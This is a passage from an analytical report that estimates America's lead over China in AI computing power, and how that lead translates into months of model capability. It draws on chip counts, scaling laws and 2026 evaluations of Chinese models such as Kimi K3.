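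The uncertainty about smuggling is large enough to explain much of the disagreement in the table. On Epoch AI's figures, the world had about 22 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, of which China had obtained about 1.2 million legally or from its own factories. If the United States had 72 percent of the total, it led China by about 13 to 1 before counting smuggled chips. Adding the low estimate for smuggling reduces the lead to about 11 to 1, the median to between 8 and 9 to 1, and the high estimate to less than 6 to 1. People who agree on every legal sale could therefore still disagree about the lead by a factor of two, though this calculation is rough because it combines estimates made at different times.

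### What a chip is worth

The usual conversion into H100 equivalents compares chips by their peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* cautions that this measure is incomplete. The result depends partly on the number of bits. A chip can store each number in 16, 8 or 4 bits, and using fewer bits makes the arithmetic faster but less accurate. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, such as the B300, can calculate in 4 bits, but its older Hopper chips, such as the H100, can't. Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) calculates that, without exports or smuggling, the United States would add 21 times as much compute as China in 2026 with Blackwell chips measured at 8 bits, or 49 times as much with them measured at 4 bits. The lower figure was more realistic at the time, because the institute found no evidence that developers were yet using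 4-bit arithmetic for training at scale.

A comparison of two individual chips shows how much else the choice of measure can hide. Epoch AI compares the B300 with the Ascend 950DT, the newest chip from Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips:

| Measure | Nvidia B300 | Huawei Ascend 950DT | Nvidia's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak 4-bit operations per second | 13.5 × 10<sup>15</sup> | 2 × 10<sup>15</sup> | 6.75 times |
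| Approximate price | $40,000 | $20,000 | |
| Operations per dollar | | | 3.4 times |
| Memory bandwidth | 8 TB per second | 4 TB per second | 2 times |
| Memory bandwidth per dollar | | | None |

Memory bandwidth is the rate at which a chip moves data between its memory and the circuits that do the arithmetic. Training usually depends more on arithmetic, and serving users more on bandwidth. Huawei's chips are therefore a better substitute for Nvidia's for running models than for training them. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* reports that the bandwidth of Chinese chips improved by about 24 percent a year between 2017 and 2025, and that Chinese hardware was catching up on this measure. Parrack's estimate that the United States could run about nine times as many AI workers as China assumes that arithmetic operations are the limit. If bandwidth is the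 real limit, the US advantage would be smaller wherever China uses its own chips.

Large training runs also depend on the connections between chips. Huawei links 384 chips into one high-speed system, compared with 72 in Nvidia's standard rack, and Epoch AI considers this the area where Huawei is most competitive. But Huawei's software is much less mature than Nvidia's, so its chips probably achieve a smaller fraction of their theoretical speed. According to the Institute for Progress, Chinese developers still train overwhelmingly on American chips. Counting Huawei's chips at their theoretical speed therefore probably overstates China's strength in training.

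### Countries, developers and the pooling argument

Individual developers train the models, so their shares matter as well as the national totals. AI Futures Project estimated in 2025 that Google had about 15 percent of the world's advanced AI compute, though it used some of this for other purposes. OpenAI had 5 to 10 percent and the Chinese developer DeepSeek barely 1 percent. On these figures, Google had about 15 times as much compute as DeepSeek, and OpenAI had 5 to 10 times as much, so a ratio between developers can be higher or lower than the national one. Parrack's comparison gives only 3.5 to 1. If that is right and the national ratio is 9 to 1, the Chinese developer's share of China's compute is about 2.6 times the American developer's share of US compute.

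China could go further and pool its compute on purpose. AI Futures Project gave China 15 percent of world compute and imagined that the government would put two-thirds of it, or 10 percent of the world's total, into a single national project. The United States had 75 percent, but spread it over many companies, of which the largest might have 15 to 20 percent of the world total by 2027. The national lead of 5 to 1 would then shrink to between 1.5 and 2 to 1 for the projects that matter. In general:

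lead over the pooled project = national ratio × leading American developer's share of US compute ÷ pooled share of Chinese compute

In the lower case, an American developer with a fifth of the American total has 5 × 0.2 ÷ 0.67 = 1.5 times as much compute as China would have by pooling two-thirds of its own. If China pooled all of its compute, the two would have equal amounts.

The argument is much weaker if the national ratio is 9 to 1. The same American developer would then have 9 × 0.2 = 1.8 times as much compute as the whole of China, so China could not match it even by pooling all its compute. China could match only a developer with less than about 11 percent of American compute. Whether pooling is a serious threat therefore depends on the national ratio, which is uncertain, and estimates of it depend on how many smuggled chips China is assumed to have.

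A government that pooled two-thirds of its country's AI chips would also have to take them from companies that use them to serve customers and develop competing models. It would then have to make Nvidia and Huawei chips in many locations work together, or give them separate parts of the work. AI Futures Project considered it generous to China to assume that pooling there would be quick and nearly complete. If the United States responded by pooling its own compute, the comparison would return to the national ratio, though American companies would presumably resist as well.

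Finally, a developer can use for research only the compute it doesn't need to serve customers. The Carnegie Endowment notes that OpenAI used most of its compute for research in 2024, a category that excludes both training its public models and running them. Suppose an American developer has 3.5 times as much compute as its Chinese rival, but uses 60 percent of it to serve customers while the rival uses 30 percent. Its lead in compute for research and training is then only 2 to 1. Chinese developers seem to have smaller businesses to support, since Epoch AI estimates that the six leading ones earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. But revenue is a poor guide to chip use, because many Chinese companies charge little.

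Parrack turns the same division to America's advantage. If China spent half of its compute on research, an American developer could match that amount and leave the United States with 17 times as much compute as China for everything else:

(9 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 17

This assumes that only one American developer does the matching. If five competing developers each did it, the ratio would be 13, which is still a very large advantage. But some of the extra American computing power is used for similar research that several companies do separately.

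### Where the ratio is heading

Huawei's production is the best indicator of what China could do without American chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, nearly twice as many as in 2025, and Nvidia to make 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are also much slower, so its expected output amounts to 880,000 H100 equivalents, less than 4 percent of Nvidia's 23 million. Both figures are higher than the Institute for Progress had forecast for 2026, which was about 630,000 for all Chinese chipmakers together and about 16 million for Nvidia.

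Much of Huawei's growth comes from supplies it can't easily replace. AI chips need *high-bandwidth memory*, stacks of memory placed next to the processor, and China makes very little of it. Only about 240,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips in 2026 will use Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory. Half will use a slower substitute, and most of the rest will use foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. Chinese memory makers should reduce Nvidia's advantage in usable memory to about 11 times by 2028, but Nvidia will by then get about 9 times as much computing out of each gigabyte. Together, these give Nvidia an advantage of roughly 100 to 1, so Huawei's output could stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's if it used only Chinese memory.

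Huawei also has trouble making the processors. The Institute for Progress cites estimates from 2025 that only 5 to 20 percent of Huawei's AI chips worked when they came off the production line, compared with perhaps 60 to 80 percent of Nvidia's. Export controls prevent Huawei's manufacturer, SMIC, from buying the most advanced chipmaking machines, and Epoch AI doubts that China will have its own versions before 2030. AI Futures Project thinks China could make large numbers of its own chips in the early 2030s if enforcement of the controls remains mediocre, or in the late 2030s if it becomes strict.

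Satellite images give a more direct view of Chinese capacity. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* follows a Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia and estimates its compute from the cooling equipment on the buildings and what is known about the chips. The site had about 19,000 H100 equivalents in June 2025 and 81,000 in August 2026, and should reach 141,000 in early 2028. In November 2026, it had 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Horinger has grown quickly, but over the next year and a half it is expected to grow more slowly than world compute. A site of this size has less than half a percent of the world's compute, so China would need more than 20 such sites to pool 10 percent.

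American policy could change the ratio much faster than Chinese factories can. In December 2025, after refusing to allow exports of the B30A, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the older H200 to China. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026), some researchers estimated that the resulting policy would allow China to buy just under a million H200s. An H200 has the same processor as an H100, so that many would provide more compute than Huawei's entire output in 2026. The Institute for Progress calculated that unlimited sales could cut the American lead in newly added compute to between 6.7 to 1 and 1.2 to 1. Phillips-Robins and Tan (2026), in *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*, object that the rules try to keep China's chips a generation behind when they should protect the American lead in total compute. Enough older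 chips can still add up to a large total.

The remote-access rule of November 2026 pushes in the opposite direction. Parekh (2026), in *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse*, describes a month in which Washington and American developers acted against smuggled chips, rented chips and distillation. It is too early to know how well this will work or how long it will last. In *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December, Rhodium Group compares two futures, one in which Washington bargains with Beijing over chips and one in which it strictly enforces the controls, and considers a middle path more likely than either.

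China's main advantage is that it generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States. In America, limited grid capacity, slow permits and political opposition are making it harder to build data centers, and the Carnegie Endowment calls the American lead in construction fragile for this reason. Counts of chips sold include chips sitting in warehouses waiting for power, which nobody can use for training. China loses part of its advantage because its chips are less efficient. Huawei's large systems do about 40% as much computing per watt as Nvidia's best Blackwell servers, according to the Institute for Progress. AI Futures Project therefore expects chips to remain a tighter limit than electricity through 2028, and electricity to favor China if the decisive period of AI development comes in the 2030s.

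## How computing power becomes model capability

Developers value chips because models trained with more compute have turned out better, and the improvement has been regular enough to plan around. It is also regular enough to estimate how much capability, and how many months, a compute lead of 9 to 1 or 3.5 to 1 gives. Both gains are smaller than the ratios suggest, because each further step of improvement requires multiplying the compute again.

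### Scaling laws

A language model learns by predicting the next *token* (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text. Its *loss* measures how badly it predicts. The loss is low if the model gave a high probability to the token that actually came next. Scaling laws are formulas that relate loss to training compute. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, use one that dates from 2022:

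loss = 1070 × C<sup>−0.155</sup> + 1.7

C is the number of operations in the training run. The 1.7 is loss that no amount of compute can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. The rest, the *reducible loss*, falls as a power of compute, so each tenfold increase in compute multiplies it by 10<sup>−0.155</sup>, or about 0.7.

| Training compute (operations) | Reducible loss | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
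| 10<sup>24</sup> | 0.204 | 1.904 |
| 10<sup>25</sup> | 0.143 | 1.843 |
| 10<sup>26</sup> | 0.100 | 1.800 |
| 10<sup>27</sup> | 0.070 | 1.770 |

Each tenfold increase in compute cuts the reducible loss by 30 percent, so the absolute improvement shrinks from 0.061 to 0.043 to 0.030. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues calculate in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) that halving this loss takes about 90 times the compute. Doubling an army quadruples its strength under Lanchester's square law, but doubling the compute of a training run cuts its reducible loss by only a tenth. A 9 to 1 lead in compute cuts the loss by 29 percent, and a 3.5 to 1 lead cuts it by 18 percent.

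Users care more about what a model can do than about its loss. Tests of ability, called *benchmarks*, are hard to compare across years because new models soon get nearly everything right. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale. They gave each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty, and assumed that a model's score rises along an S-shaped curve as its capability increases relative to the benchmark's difficulty. Capability rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute, although they built the scale without compute data. Each doubling of compute therefore added roughly the same amount of capability.

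Ho and colleagues estimated the effect of compute by comparing models within each of three generations of Meta's Llama family, where models share the same methods but differ in compute. On average, ten times the compute added about 0.39 units of capability, a little over a third of the roughly 1.05 units between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* uses exam results to estimate, with large error bars, that a tenfold increase in effective compute adds about one standard deviation of human ability, enough to move an average candidate ahead of 84 percent of the others.

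### Effective compute

Better methods let a developer reach the same capability with less compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model that does much better than GPT-3 on a test of general knowledge, although both took the same amount of compute to train. In terms of effective compute, such a gain is equivalent to having more chips, so a method that needs only a third of the compute for the same capability triples the effective compute of everyone who uses it. Epoch AI calls these gains *software progress*, which includes better training data as well as better algorithms.

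Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) points out that when software progress helps two developers equally, the ratio between them doesn't change, so a tenfold gap stays tenfold. But the progress does help the follower reach the leader's present level sooner.

### Turning a ratio into months

Suppose that the leader has R times as much effective compute as the follower, and that both multiply theirs by G every year. The follower reaches the leader's present level after T years, when G<sup>T</sup> = R. Taking logarithms gives:

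lead time in years = ln(R) ÷ ln(G)

This is the earlier formula for Alder and Birch, the capability gap divided by the follower's rate of improvement. Capability rises with the logarithm of effective compute, so the gap is proportional to ln(R) and the yearly improvement to ln(G). The capability gained from each tenfold increase in compute scales both equally, so it cancels out. For a tenfold lead (R = 10) and growth of 4.5 times a year (G = 4.5), the lead time is 2.30 ÷ 1.50 = 1.53 years, or about 18 months.

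| Yearly growth in effective compute | What the figure includes | Lead of 10 to 1 | Lead of 3.5 to 1 | Lead of 2 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 times | Training compute only | 18 months | 10 months | 6 months |
| 13.5 times | Training compute and better training algorithms | 11 months | 6 months | 3 months |
| 30 times | Both of these and improvements made after the main training run | 8 months | 4 months | 2 months |
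| 50 times | Newer estimates of training compute and all software progress | 7 months | 4 months | 2 months |

The growth figures of 4.5, 13.5 and 30 come from *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). The compute used in notable frontier training runs has grown by a factor of 4.5 a year since 2010, mostly because of higher spending, according to Epoch AI. For 2022 to 2024, the 90 percent confidence interval is wide, from 1.5 to 11.8, partly because developers stopped publishing the compute of their largest models. Better training algorithms contribute another factor of three, which gives 13.5. The estimate for algorithms covers 2012 to 2023 and excludes improvements made after the main training run, such as teaching a model to use tools or to reason at length before answering. Anthropic informally guessed that these later improvements add a further factor of three, but gave no reasoning.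 The product is about 40, which the paper cautiously describes as more than 30.

Newer estimates are mostly higher. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, estimates that frontier training compute has grown 5 times a year since 2020. The best guess for software progress in *The least understood driver of AI progress* is 10 times a year, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 50. Multiplied together, these give the 50 in the table. The forecaster Eli Lifland's best guess, in *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware*, is 6.3 times a year from software and 4.5 from compute, or 28 times in all. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) measures how fast the compute needed to match an existing capability has fallen. Its central results range from 16 to 60 times a year, depending on the averaging method, and its forecast for the following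 year is about 20. This catch-up rate is the right input for the lead-time formula, though it may include gains from copying stronger models. If compute grows 5 times a year and software improves 20 times a year, a tenfold lead lasts six months.

These estimates differ widely, but lead time varies much less because it depends on the logarithm of the growth rate. If compute grows fivefold a year, a tenfold lead is worth 12 months at the low end of Epoch AI's range for software progress (2 times a year) and about 5 months at the high end (50 times a year).

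Ho and colleagues' capability scale allows a check without adding up separate growth rates. On that scale, the frontier rose by about 0.55 units a year, and a tenfold increase in compute added 0.39 units, or about eight months of progress. Estimates from the three Llama generations range from six to ten months.

Astral Codex Ten equates a tenfold compute lead with one to two years, or with half to one model generation, where a full generation is the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5. One year is right if effective compute grows tenfold a year, the rate used in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* Two years would require growth of only 3.2 times a year, less than the growth in training compute alone. If effective compute grows 28 to 50 times a year, a tenfold lead equals seven or eight months. Even half a generation is more than the Llama comparison supports.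 Both estimates therefore seem to overstate the leader's advantage, unless software progress has been much slower than most estimates suggest.

### When the formula misleads

Some research suggests that the formula understates the lead. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared old and new training methods and found that many of the gains grow with the size of the training run. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10<sup>15</sup> operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10<sup>16</sup>. The paper estimates software progress at about 2.1 times a year and attributes 88 percent of it, measured in logarithms, to methods that help more at larger scale.

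In that case, a leader with more compute also gets more out of the same methods. Suppose compute grows 4.5 times a year and software progress multiplies effective compute by another 2.1. The simple formula then puts a tenfold lead in compute at about 12 months. But if 88 percent of the software gain depends on scale, that tenfold lead becomes a 27-fold lead in effective compute, and the lead time rises to nearly 18 months. Measured software progress would then be largely a side effect of buying more chips, and the 18 months in the top row of the table would be about right.

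There is little evidence for this. The experiments used at most 10<sup>18</sup> operations, and the paper extrapolated from them to 10<sup>23</sup>. Epoch AI also notes that models improved during a year in which training compute grew little, and thinks this is more likely due to better data than to methods that depend on scale.

If the two sides grow at different rates, G in the formula is the follower's growth rate. Suppose that software progress is tenfold a year, and that export controls limit the follower's compute growth to twofold a year while the leader's compute grows fivefold. A tenfold lead then lasts nine months instead of seven. A year later, the ratio has grown to 25 to 1, which is a lead of 13 months.

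Growth could slow for everyone, too. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the compute for a frontier training run costs about $500 million, and the next generation may cost $1 billion to $10 billion. Companies may stop increasing their spending if revenue doesn't follow. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* adds that larger investments take longer to carry out. Renting chips takes almost no time, but building a data center takes a year or two, and building a new cutting-edge chip factory takes four or five. The total computing power of the chips sold each quarter grows by a factor of 2.5 a year, so training runs can't grow by a factor of 5 a year forever. If their growth slowed to a factor of 2.5 a year, and software progress were a factor of 10, a tenfold lead would last about nine months. If compute stopped growing and software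 progress were only a factor of 3 a year, the lead would last just over two years.

Faster progress shortens the time a follower needs to close a given gap in capability. In September 2024 OpenAI released the first *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before answering. Since then the frontier has risen by 14 points a year on Epoch AI's capability index, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason this way. A follower seven points behind needs 14 months to catch up at the slower rate and 6 months at the faster one, so each month of the shorter lead represents more than twice as much capability. A pause also uses up more of the lead when progress is faster. A three-month pause uses up about a sixth of a tenfold lead in effective compute if effective compute grows 4.5-fold a year, and over 40 percent if it grows 50-fold.

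### How much of the frontier comes from compute

The lead-time formula takes it for granted that compute drives capability. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, examined how far this is true, using 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They wanted to separate the effect of compute from progress shared by the whole field, from the methods of particular developers, and from whatever was peculiar to each model. Their main measure of capability was the score on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions on many subjects, corrected for lucky guesses. They fitted this equation:

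ln(y ÷ (1 − y)) = constant + 0.79 × log<sub>10</sub>(C) + period + developer + remainder

Here y is the share of correct answers, so the left side is the logarithm of the odds of answering correctly. C is training compute. The period term captures what models released around the same time have in common, and the developer term captures what a company's models have in common. The remainder is specific to each model. With a coefficient of 0.79, ten times the compute multiplies the odds by about 2.2. That would raise a score of 50 percent to 69 percent, or 80 percent to 90 percent.

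The same coefficient, 0.79, converts the other terms into compute. The term for the latest period is 0.69 higher than the term for the earliest, so shared progress had the same effect as using 10<sup>0.69 ÷ 0.79</sup>, or about 7.5, times as much compute. The midpoints of the two periods are about 19 months apart, so the gain was about 3.5 times a year, close to the older estimate of 3.

Developers also differed in how efficiently they used their compute. DeepSeek was 2.3 times as efficient as small developers, and Microsoft was about 61 times as efficient. Efficiency varied nearly as much within companies. After allowing for release date, a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency got 41 times as much out of its compute as one at the 10th percentile from the same developer. That gap is larger than almost every estimate of America's compute lead over China, so a developer can waste a large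 compute advantage on a poorly designed model.

At the frontier, however, compute dominated. The best model of the earliest period was Meta's Llama 2 70B, which scored 30 percent. The best of the latest period was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which scored 85 percent and used about 5,000 times as much training compute. Mertens and colleagues attribute 77 percent of the older model's performance to compute and 88 percent of the newer one's, which they summarise as 80 to 90 percent. The improvement between the two models was about 2.5 in log-odds:

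| Source of the improvement | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|
| More training compute | +2.9 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 |
| Developer's own methods | +0.3 |
| Remainder specific to the model | −1.3 |

The remainder is negative because GPT-4.5 was less efficient relative to OpenAI's other models than Llama 2 70B was relative to Meta's other models. The increase in compute alone would have produced a larger improvement than the actual one.

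Methods mattered far more below the frontier. Among major developers, the compute needed to score 15 percent fell by a factor of 50 over the period. With small developers included, it fell by a factor of nearly 8,000. A compute lead therefore helps a developer stay in first place much more than it helps keep any particular capability exclusive, because the compute needed to reproduce a capability soon falls to a level that others have.

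The figure of 80 to 90 percent applies only to the best models. Across all 809 models, compute explains 32 percent of the variation in scores, while residual differences between individual models account for 47 percent. The finding also depends heavily on one benchmark, though a mathematics test gave a similar result, with compute's share at the frontier falling from 75 to 73 percent. Training compute for closed models such as GPT-4.5 is estimated by outsiders, but excluding those models did not change the main conclusion.

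A more serious problem is that the data used by Mertens and colleagues end before nearly all of the progress from reasoning. They left out reasoning models because they had no figures for the compute such models use while answering. When they added ten early ones, scale remained the largest influence on frontier progress but mattered less.

The study also measures a correlation, so some of the improvement it attributes to compute may come from better data and researchers, which companies that can afford more compute can usually afford as well. Its results for separate groups of models suggest that returns to compute diminish for larger models. Ten times the compute tripled the odds of a correct answer among major developers' smaller models, but multiplied them by only 1.6 among their larger ones. At that lower rate, the extra compute behind GPT-4.5 would still account for 1.7 of the 2.5 points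 of improvement.

### Whether models converge

*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, of which Thompson is also an author, uses diminishing returns to argue that a lead in compute eventually stops mattering. It compares a leading developer with a "meek" one that never spends more than $1,000 on training a model. Loss follows the scaling law above. Each year, better hardware gives everyone 1.4 times as many operations per dollar, and shared algorithms make each operation 2.8 times as useful. The meek developer's effective compute therefore grows 3.9 times a year without any increase in spending. The leader also spends 3.6 times more each year, so its effective compute grows 14 times a year. If both start with C<sub>0</sub> operations, the gap after t years is:

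gap in loss = 1070 × (C<sub>0</sub> × 3.9<sup>t</sup>)<sup>−0.155</sup> − 1070 × (C<sub>0</sub> × 14<sup>t</sup>)<sup>−0.155</sup>

Both terms shrink towards zero, so the gap must eventually close. If both developers start with 10<sup>20</sup> operations, which cost $1,000 in the paper, the gap peaks at 0.20 after a little over three years. It falls to 0.09 after ten years and 0.01 after twenty. By the tenth year the leader is spending more than 300,000 times as much as its rival. Gundlach and colleagues call the period before the gap closes a "governance window", in which a few large developers can learn to handle powerful models before everyone has them.

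The gap in loss can shrink without the lead in months shrinking. With the same growth rates, the difference in loss is small after ten years, but the meek developer needs another nine years to reach the level the leader has by then. Chinese developers are also far from meek in this sense, since they keep adding compute. A rival that always has a ninth of the leader's effective compute stays the same number of months behind, but if both sides' effective compute grows 14-fold a year, the gap in loss shrinks by about a third every year.

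Gundlach and colleagues found mixed evidence of convergence in real models. Models that cost between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens had rapidly approached the best models at any price. But when the researchers compared models by size, a rough stand-in for training compute, the gap looked constant or even growing. They also doubt that their argument holds once models learn from trial and error or from data they generate themselves, because such models are no longer just approaching the limits of predicting human text.

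The main objection is that a small difference in error can separate success from failure on a long task. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, consider a model that gets each step of a task right with probability p and fails the whole task if it makes a single mistake. The number of steps it can complete with an overall success rate of s is:

H = ln(s) ÷ ln(p)

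A model that gets each step right 99 percent of the time has about a 50 percent chance of completing a 69-step task. With the same chance of success, a model that is right 99.5 percent of the time can complete 138 steps, and one that is right 99.9 percent of the time can complete 693. The three models would score almost the same on a test of single steps.

The researchers tested this with a simple task. The model received a list of common words, each paired with a number, and then had to add the number for one word per turn to a running total. Because the researchers supplied both the knowledge and the plan, the model could fail only in carrying it out. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best of the open models in this experiment fell below 50 percent accuracy within 15 turns. Larger models lasted much longer than smaller ones. Accuracy also fell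 as the task went on, although the formula assumes it stays constant, partly because models made more mistakes after seeing their own earlier ones. Earlier mistakes didn't have this effect on reasoning models.

It is uncertain how much extra compute lengthens the tasks a model can complete. If errors per step fall in proportion to reducible loss, ten times the compute makes the longest feasible task only 1.4 times as long, though this estimate ignores a model's ability to notice and correct its mistakes. Ho and colleagues linked their capability scale to *time horizons*, the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long people need for it. Their results imply that ten times the compute makes time horizons about four times as long. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) found that time horizons and OpenAI's research compute had grown at nearly the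 same exponential rate, so a tenfold increase in compute accompanied a roughly tenfold increase in task length. But that increase also includes the effects of everything else that improved during those years.

Fogelson and colleagues, including all three researchers behind the "meek models" argument, now conclude that convergence depends on what is measured. They prove that any measure with an upper limit, such as the percentage of correct answers, converges in the long run even if the leader's compute grows exponentially faster. Measures without a limit, such as the length of feasible tasks, generally don't converge unless they rise extremely slowly with compute. In chess, for example, a cheap phone can already beat the world champion, so more compute adds nothing against human players, but it can still decide a game between two chess programs.

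The same distinction affects what export controls can achieve. Some dangers depend on a fixed threshold, such as whether a model can guide a novice through the key steps of making a biological weapon. With less compute, a rival's model reaches that threshold later, but it still gets there as long as the rival's effective compute keeps growing. In cyberattacks, a lead in compute may give a lasting advantage, because speed and the ability to adapt to an active defender have no obvious upper limit, and a slightly better model might win every time.

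## How large the capability gap is and whether it follows the compute gap

If the United States has 7 to 9 times as much compute as China, and effective compute grows 28 to 50 times a year, then by the lead-time formula, Chinese developers would be about six to eight months behind. Estimates of the actual gap in 2026 range from a few weeks to nine months. Some analysts give the gap as a percentage, which makes it look much smaller.

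### Measurements in months

Epoch AI has tracked the gap between American and Chinese models since 2023. Its Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores on many benchmarks into one number, much like Ho and colleagues' scale. For each day, Epoch AI calculates how long ago the best American model last scored no higher than the best Chinese model does that day, counting scores within one point of each other as equal. The gap has averaged 7 months and ranged from 4 to 14, and every model at the frontier during that time was American.

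Measured this way, the gap grows by a day every day until a Chinese developer releases a better model, and then it drops suddenly. It had reached 14 months by May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4. At the end of 2025 it was about eight months, because no Chinese model had yet passed o3, which OpenAI released in April.

In April 2026 the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested V4 Pro, a new model from DeepSeek. Like Ho and colleagues, CAISI (2026) estimated a capability for each model and a difficulty for each task. On its scale, a model that scores 400 points higher than another has ten times the odds of solving a given task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 14 times as high. V4 Pro was roughly level with GPT-5, which had come out eight months earlier.

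The gap was smaller for the next Chinese model that CAISI reported on, GLM-5.2, which the Beijing developer Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) released in June 2026. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), its overall ability was similar to that of GPT-5.2, which was then six months old. In cyber tasks, such as finding ways to exploit software flaws, it matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was then only four months old.

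### Kimi K3

On July 16, 2026, Moonshot, another Beijing developer, released Kimi K3. Fortune reported that analysts had not expected a Chinese model this strong until early 2027. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 beat the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, in one set of coding tests. Chow (2026) wrote in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* that the American lead had seemingly shrunk from months to weeks. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, said China had caught up.

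According to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*, the testing company Artificial Analysis ranked K3 above Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and below only Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* puts K3's release 49 days after Opus 4.8's and 37 days after Fable 5's. On that ranking, K3 was five to seven weeks behind when it was released, which explains the claim of "weeks".

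K3 did worse on other tests. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two tests by the British and American governments' testing institutes. In the first, models had to attack a simulated company network, a task of 32 steps. On average, K3 got to step 17 and GLM-5.2 to step 11, while the best American models reached 28.5. In the second, the institutes gave the models 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. The best American models turned an average of 20 of these into attacks that could run any code on the target machine, while K3 turned none. These tests cover only cyber skills, and the institutes called them preliminary.

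Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, judged Moonshot's model to be at least four months behind overall, and his best guess was six. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and so not a neutral judge, called its scores exceptionally strong but found it brittle (*Import AI 465*, 2026). He suspected that Moonshot had tuned it to the benchmarks.

Estimates from the following months still differed. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reported on a Mozilla study of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. In China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University put the gap at two to three months. Dan Wang estimated six to nine months in November. Later that month, Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the gap could be up to nine months, citing export controls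 and a crackdown on distillation.

| Month in 2026 | Source | Basis | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | CAISI | Tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 months |
| June | CAISI | Tests of GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
| July | Chow | New models from Moonshot and Alibaba | Weeks |
| July | Mowshowitz | Overall judgment of Kimi K3 | At least 4 months, probably 6 |
| September | Mozilla, in Tom's Hardware | Chinese open-weight models | 4 months |
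| October | Zhang, in China Daily | Expert judgment | 2 to 3 months |
| November | Hoover Institution | Expert judgment | 6 to 9 months |

The table gives some support to the view that the gap narrowed in mid-2026. It doesn't establish a trend, because only the two CAISI figures were made by the same method. The American models also kept changing. A Chinese model that was four months behind in September would have been six months behind in November if nobody in China had released a better one.

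### Why one gap can be both 3 percent and seven months

Stanford University's *AI Index* for 2026 put the gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7 percent. According to The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026), this figure comes from Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two models' answers and the votes are converted into ratings like those of chess players. In March 2026 the best American model had 1,503 points and the best Chinese model had 1,464.

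Under the standard formula for such ratings, a 39-point lead means users prefer the leading model about 56 percent of the time. Expressing the lead as a percentage of the score (39 out of 1,464, or 2.7 percent) means very little, because the scale's zero point is arbitrary. If Arena subtracted 1,000 points from every model's score, the percentage would rise to 8.4 without any vote or ranking changing.

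A model can also be much more capable than another even if voters prefer it only 56 percent of the time. Epoch AI points out that voters preferred GPT-5 to the smaller GPT-5 mini about that often. The two models are nearly six points apart on the Epoch Capabilities Index. At the recent rate of 14 points a year, that gap is about five months of progress. Many users ask questions that both models answer well, so their votes depend on style.

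Even on the Epoch index, a gap of several months can look small when expressed as a percentage. At the end of 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154.0 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max scored 145.3. The difference is less than 6 percent, but it equals more than seven months of progress because frontier scores rise by only about 9 percent a year.

The same caution applies to a widely quoted series from Bloomberg Intelligence, the research arm of the financial news company. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that the gap averaged 10 to 15 percent over the year before June 2026 and fell to 6 percent in June. By October, after the release of a new DeepSeek model, it was about 3 percent. These figures suggest that Chinese models were catching up on the tests used, but nobody can convert them into months without knowing how fast American scores rise on the same scale.

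*Saturated* tests, on which every good model gets nearly everything right, also make the gap look small. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 and Mythos Preview, a more capable Anthropic model, show how much depends on the choice of test:

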